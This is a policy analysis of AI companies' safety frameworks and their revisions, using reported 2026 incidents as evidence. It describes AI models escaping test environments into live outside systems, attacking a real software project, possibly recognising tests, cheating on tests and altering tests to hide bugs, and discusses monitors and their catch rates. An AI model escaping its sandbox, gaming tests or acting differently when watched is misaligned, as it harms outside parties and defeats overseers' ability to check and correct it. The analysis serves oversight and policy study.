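### Models that entered real systems during tests

In 2026, several AI companies had a more serious kind of failure, in which models got into outside systems during capability tests. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that in July, agents under evaluation got out of their test environment and into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup error had connected them to the internet.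 CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar incidents.

Nobody outside these companies knows how many tests they ran, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate here either. There was a clear rule, though, that a security test should not affect anyone who hasn't agreed to it. Anthropic faulted its models as well as the setup error, judging that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in those four cases.

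In a similar incident during one of the UK AI Security Institute's own tests, a Claude model targeted a real software project. The institute says no harm resulted. When it later replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often. Outputs identifying the scenario as a test also became more common, so the newer models may be safer or only better at recognizing tests.

As far as outsiders can see, the companies have so far responded mainly by investigating and disclosing the incidents. NASA also investigated its damaged O-rings, yet its standards slipped over several years of flights. Barkett and colleagues argue that every generation of AI released without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards. It will be fairer to judge the companies by how they treat such incidents after many have occurred, especially if the earlier ones did little damage.

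Regulators don't seem to have set a limit on how often a model may escape a test. Such a limit could backfire if companies had to count their own models' escapes, because the company that looked least carefully would report the fewest.

### Errors that nobody reports

All of these records include an AI error only if someone noticed it, could trace it to AI and had a reason to report it. Fake citations are unusually easy to catch, since opposing lawyers are paid to look for mistakes and can check in minutes whether a case exists. Even so, Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* (2026) says the true number is unknown and calls for mandatory reporting of sanctions.

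Scientific papers give an idea of how many AI errors can go unnoticed. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, without relying on complaints, and conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone. Moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of them. A database of scandals about fake references would have missed nearly all of them.

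Case counts also rise with use. If ten times as many lawyers use chatbots and each is half as likely to file a fake citation, the number of cases goes up fivefold even though lawyers have become more careful. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) notes that the 719 cases known at the time were arguably a tiny fraction of American litigation. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

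Better detection could have a similar effect. eDiscovery Today doubts that it explains the rise, because people would also have found more cases from 2023 and 2024. That argument is reasonable but not decisive, since judges and opposing lawyers have little reason to recheck citations in cases that ended years ago.

One way to allow for growing use is to look at shares instead of totals. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) had three language models label 1,339 reports in the public AI Incident Database. A report counted as overreliance only if all three agreed that people had relied on an AI system without adequate checking or supervision. The number of these reports rose along with the use of AI, but they made up a sustained share of all incidents over the decade to 2025. That share might have climbed if people had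 become much more careless, but it also depends on what else people report. A wave of deepfake reports, for instance, would lower it even if users were checking less than before.

A court system could get a much better number by copying the method Yin describes, drawing 1,000 filings at random each year and checking every citation in them. If 2% of the filings contained a fake citation, the estimate would be accurate to within about 0.9 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The court could then compare its penalties with the number of errors lawyers make, including those nobody complained about.

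## How failure thresholds are set for more capable models

Courts can count the fake citations lawyers file and then adjust the penalties. AI companies can't wait to count failures that could each kill thousands of people, so they have to decide in advance how much risk to accept. There is little direct evidence that people's tolerance for chatbot errors affects those decisions. But companies have loosened some of their own safety rules, sometimes because of what competitors might do.

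### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a company's published policy for preventing its AI models from causing catastrophic harm. Under most frameworks, the company tests each new model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If the model reaches a defined level, the company must have certain safeguards in place before going further.

OpenAI's framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model is at the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach that level.

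These levels are capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. Few frameworks have a risk threshold, which is a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm.

The safeguards also fail some of the time. A filter meant to block questions about weapons will let some through, so a complete rule would state how many it may miss. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that none of the 12 companies they assessed had set a limit of this kind, such as a rule that fewer than 1% of attempts to trick a model may succeed.

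Companies use numbers to define some capability thresholds. One of OpenAI's is AI that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for AI that doubles the rate of progress. If a normal year makes training nine times as effective, a year at double the rate would make it about 81 times as effective. Companies can observe how fast their models improve, but they have no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate how likely one is.

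### What twelve companies say about acceptable risk

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion it didn't mention, 50% for a moderately detailed commitment with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. The researchers gave equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the company's decisions.

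Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores for risk tolerance, meaning the most risk a company will accept, were among the lowest. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and the other nine companies scored below 10%.

| What the framework should do | Scores |
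| --- | --- |
| Describe the unacceptable outcome, at least in words | 75% for Meta, at least 25% for seven others, less for the remaining four |
| State the tolerated risk as a probability and a severity | 10% for Meta, OpenAI and Magic as partial credit, though no company did it |
| Seek outside guidance or public input on the tolerance | 10% for Google DeepMind, 0% for nearly all the others |
| Justify departures from industry norms | 0% for nearly all companies |

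Some companies define the harm they want to prevent quite precisely. For misuse, xAI sets the figure at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. OpenAI calls harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. But OpenAI's definition doesn't limit how likely that harm can be, so the company could accept a one in ten chance of it or a one in ten million chance.

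The scores measure what companies have promised in writing, not what they do. A company could get a good score for clearly defining a dangerously high threshold. The criteria are also demanding, since aviation had decades of accidents to learn from. SaferAI, the organization behind the assessment, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

Low scores can't show that companies have become more tolerant of failure, because no company had previously stated what probability of failure it would accept. There was no earlier standard for the first chatbots either. But without a stated probability, outsiders would also find it hard to notice if companies lowered their standards.

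### The case for stating a number

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use that figure to help set their capability thresholds.

Suppose the limit for a new model is an added 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. Experts estimate that 20 groups a year would attempt such an attack, and that the model's help would raise each group's chance of success from almost zero to 1 in 10,000. The added risk is

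20 × 1/10,000 = 1/500

This is 20 times the limit, so the model has crossed the capability threshold, and its safeguards must stop at least 95% of the attempts. The calculation produces the number that Stelling and colleagues couldn't find in any framework, but it depends heavily on guesses. If 200 groups tried instead of 20, the safeguards would have to stop 99.5%.

Koessler and colleagues' best argument for this approach is that it discourages motivated reasoning. A company that has spent a fortune training a model has a strong incentive to decide that the risk is acceptable, which is harder to do if it has already published a limit. A common unit, such as expected deaths, would also let a company compare risks and avoid being strict about biological weapons but lax about cyberattacks.

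However, when the limit is fixed, people can be tempted to adjust the risk estimate instead. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, NASA would have grounded the shuttle based on its engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, but cleared it based on its managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. To make the estimate harder to skew, Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors judge each step towards an attack, so that no one person produces the final figure.

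They consider current risk estimates too unreliable to be the sole basis for any decision. For now, they recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds and use risk thresholds as one consideration in setting them. In the long run, they think regulators have the most legitimate claim to decide how much risk is acceptable.

Other industries differ widely in how much risk they accept. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country, so an AI company that wanted a lenient limit could find a respectable precedent.

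### Legal requirements for frameworks

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs it must submit a safety framework to the EU's AI Office. It must define measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and explain why those tiers keep risk acceptable. It must also allow a safety margin, and may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. The code does not specify an acceptable probability of catastrophe.

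In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the code and a similar Californian law (OpenAI, 2026). It has a section on deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and it includes risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

California can fine a large AI developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework. The fines give companies' promises some legal force, but they also give companies a reason to promise less. For example, a company might promise only to take "appropriate" measures, because it's hard to prove that such a promise was broken.

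The EU code and the AI Act's rule on "appropriate" accuracy both leave the required failure rate mostly to the company's judgment. Neither sets a number that would stop AI developers from accepting more failures if everyday products changed their sense of what is normal.

### A billion tasks a day

Suppose people give an AI agent a billion tasks a day, and it fails dangerously on one in 100,000. That is

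1,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 10,000 failures a day

An agent that fails once in 100,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of passing all 10,000 tests its developer runs before release (0.99999^10,000). By the rule of three, 10,000 passes without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below about 3 in 10,000. At a billion tasks a day, that limit would still allow 300,000 failures a day.

Limits on catastrophic failures are much harder to verify. If at most one such failure a year is acceptable across all those tasks, the limit is one in 365 billion. Confirming it would take about 1.1 trillion tasks without a catastrophic failure, or three years of use by everyone. Flight software has the same problem, but there are far fewer aircraft than AI tasks, and one crash doesn't threaten millions of people.

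Developers can add safeguards that catch failures as they happen. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that aims to alert staff within 30 minutes when it detects dangerous behaviour. The system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI's description doesn't include a catch rate, but a monitor that caught 99% of 10,000 daily failures would still miss 100 a day.

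The calculation assumes that every task carries the same small risk, but the danger depends on who is using the agent and what it can access. A billion recipe requests may carry no catastrophic risk, while one request from a skilled attacker carries a lot. A company can't learn much about attackers' requests from a clean record on recipes.

### Routes from products to catastrophic risk

Uneventful releases are weak evidence of safety, although treating them as proof is the most obvious way to set a threshold. If a company has released ten models without a catastrophe, it can be 95% confident only that the chance of catastrophe was below about 26% per release (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). Even that estimate is generous for the next model, which will be more capable than the previous ten. Barkett and colleagues recommend treating earlier releases as precedent rather than proof, and requiring new evidence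 of safety for each generation.

Everyday use could make this mistake more tempting. Developers see hundreds of millions of people use their products, mostly without harm, and may come to think of AI failures as annoying but survivable. This is plausible, but no study seems to have tested it on the people who make release decisions.

Tolerance of errors could also spread if the burden of proof moves to the people who urge caution, as it did at NASA. The shift may go unnoticed because the tests stay the same and only how people treat unclear results changes.

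Companies have handled unclear results in different ways. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risks. In August, OpenAI decided it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It applied its strictest security measures to work on Astra before it was sure. OpenAI's approach kept the burden of proof on those who wanted to proceed. Anthropic's decision relied more on judgment, though its report gave outsiders something to check.

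Published failure rates could become a benchmark too. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of Gray Swan's test runs, far less than most other models. If its successor cheated in 0.7%, OpenAI could truthfully call it an improvement, even though nobody had decided that 0.7% was safe enough. But if people gave the successor ten times as many tasks, the total number of times it cheated would be almost nine times as high.

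Some frameworks already compare a model with its rivals. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's 2025 revision allowed the company to justify releasing a model because it added little risk relative to competitors' models. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. The comparison makes sense because withholding a model does little good if criminals can use an equally dangerous one. But if every company measures itself against the others, total risk can keep rising while each company's contribution looks small. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could behave recklessly because each expects the others to.

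A regulator could also deliberately take everyday tolerance into account when setting a safety threshold. Koessler and colleagues describe three ways regulators choose an acceptable level of risk: copying other industries, weighing costs against benefits, and looking at the risks people already accept, as Starr did. The last method could mislead a regulator, because a billion people using AI doesn't show that the public accepts its risks. People often use technologies they consider too dangerous, and someone who accepts a chatbot's errors in return for its help hasn't agreed to the risk of a pandemic.

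### Why tolerance might not transfer

Ordinary chatbot errors are frequent, often visible and usually easy to correct. Someone who gets the wrong opening hours for a restaurant finds out on arrival and trusts the chatbot a little less next time. A catastrophe might happen once, without warning or any chance to correct it. Getting used to ordinary errors gives people no obvious reason to accept catastrophic ones.

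People also seem able to apply different standards to different uses of the same chatbot. Besanson and Todeschini's respondents wanted more accuracy at work than at home, so people can probably also set a stricter standard for questions about bioweapons than for questions about recipes.

Developers also treat the two kinds of failure separately. Anthropic's policy covers the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems. Other rules and teams deal with ordinary misuse and social effects. An engineer could let a chatbot be wrong about 2% of restaurants without changing the threshold for biological weapons.

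That separation can change. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework for severe risks. According to Fortune (2025), it said it would handle the danger through its terms of service and by monitoring use. OpenAI may have been right not to group persuasion with biological weapons, but a company can relax its treatment of a risk this way without changing any threshold.

The separation is weakest for agents, because the same behaviour can be a nuisance or a disaster depending on what the agent can do. A coding agent that alters a test to hide a bug wastes a programmer's time. OpenAI lists this kind of cheating, along with deception and unauthorized access, among the behaviours that will become more dangerous as models learn to carry out cyberattacks. A company that has treated cheating as a product defect for years might be slow to notice when it becomes a safety problem.

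OpenAI's account of its monitoring gives this worry some support. Before the Hugging Face incident, the company focused on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and didn't monitor every run in which a model could use tools. Afterwards, it required monitoring for all such training and evaluation runs above a certain level of capability. The earlier gaps could reflect tolerance carried over from less capable models. They could also reflect an ordinary misjudgment about where the danger was, which OpenAI corrected within weeks.

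### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic is the easiest company to examine with Barkett and colleagues' test of whether policy revisions follow safety information or competition, because it keeps a changelog. It first published its policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026.

| Version | Main changes | Direction | Main reason given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Longer gap between tests, fewer fixed testing rules, new threshold for AI research | Mixed | Rushed tests were less useful |
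| 2.1, March 2025 | New weapons threshold, no promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed | Capabilities don't fall into neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser | Theft by insiders adds little to the main risks |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No promise to keep risk acceptable regardless of competitors, new public risk reports | Looser limits, more disclosure | Competitors might not take the same precautions |
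| 3.1 to 3.3, April to May 2026 | Thresholds revised, more power for an oversight trust | Mostly stricter | Clarity and oversight |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Threshold for AI research revised, fewer staff see fully unredacted reports | Mixed | Threshold was hard to define, reports were sensitive |

The October 2024 revision looks most like NASA's treatment of the O-rings. Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had broken its own rules in several small ways. One set of tests was three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. The policy also required tests to show that a model was at least a factor of six in scale below the danger level, but Anthropic had not designed the tests in one area to show this. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three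 months to six and dropped the specific sixfold margin.

A group that breaks its rule, sees no harm and then relaxes the rule fits Vaughan's description well. But Anthropic published the breaches itself, and a three-day delay is much weaker evidence of danger than hot gas burning through a seal. It also had sensible reasons for relaxing the rule. Testing every three months had left its teams less time to improve the tests, and nobody knew how to measure the sixfold margin reliably. The same revision added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

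Anthropic explained the May 2025 change by saying that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, not from an employee stealing the model. That may be correct, but the change also made the security standard easier to meet, and it came eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard.

Anthropic's largest change to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* was the February 2026 rewrite. The 2025 version had described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept risk "below acceptable levels". In the new version, Anthropic says it can't promise this alone. It argues that if it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

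Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match those measures before going ahead. Neither promise covers a close race in which some companies are careless, which may be the most likely situation. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

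Anthropic also added checks. It must publish a risk report every three to six months explaining why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors' models being dangerous too, its board and its oversight trust must approve. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

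### OpenAI's revisions

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. Fortune reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model with more than "medium" risk. Under the new version, it would release a high-risk model with appropriate safeguards, and would consider releasing a critical-risk one if a rival had released something similar.

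The first of those changes is smaller than it sounds. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI rated the risk that remained after safeguards, so a dangerous model with good safeguards could count as medium risk. Under the 2025 version, it rates a model's capabilities and then judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. The clause about rivals does loosen the policy, although OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

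Other parts of the revision were arguably stricter. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes stronger requirements for showing that the company has sufficiently minimized a risk. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the attention to misaligned models used inside the company, but objected that the sections on safeguards mostly did not specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide, and that this made the framework a weak commitment.

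In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident and the first worrying test results for Astra, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. It also put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold and said it would revise the framework. These delays are better evidence of learning than a change of wording would be, because they were expensive and gave rivals time to catch up. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the AI companies were under growing scrutiny, so OpenAI may have been responding to the publicity as well as the danger.

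### How far the revisions can settle the question

The biggest loosening at each company involved competition. Anthropic gave it as the reason for its 2026 rewrite, and OpenAI wrote it into its 2025 framework. The clearest tightening, in August 2026, followed new safety information. Barkett and colleagues' test therefore suggests that the two loosenings were normalization and the tightening was learning.

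But responding to competition differs from getting used to danger. NASA's managers came to believe that the damaged seals were safe, while Anthropic says that some models may pose significant risks and promises to acknowledge this in its reports. A company that knowingly takes a risk because it thinks stopping would make things worse hasn't normalized the risk, though it may be wrong or making excuses. The remedy would also be different. Better evidence of danger might have led NASA to ground the shuttle, but a company facing competition may need an agreement with its competitors or a law that binds all of them.

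The timing of revisions can't settle much either, because rivals release models so often. If major releases came at random, about once a month, a revision on any given date would have about a 63% chance (1 − 1/e) of falling within 30 days after one. Of the nine completed revisions at Anthropic and OpenAI, we would expect five or six to do so by chance, and the probability of seven or more would be about 30%. Only a nearly perfect match would suggest a link, and even that wouldn't reveal the companies' reasons.

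In its changelog, Anthropic cites difficult tests, unclear definitions, new views of the threats and what competitors might do, but not users' tolerance of mistakes. Staff could still have absorbed a relaxed attitude to errors from everyday products without writing it down, and published policies are unlikely to reveal it. Minutes of the meetings where executives approved a release would be better evidence, especially if someone had cited an earlier product's safe record as a reason to accept a risk.

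OpenAI's planned rewrite is a fairer test than the past revisions because Astra has already crossed the old Critical threshold for cybersecurity. If the new version keeps that threshold and requires stronger safeguards, OpenAI will have learned from the incident. If it raises the threshold above Astra's abilities without new evidence that they are less dangerous than OpenAI thought, the change would look much more like NASA redefining how much damage an O-ring could take.
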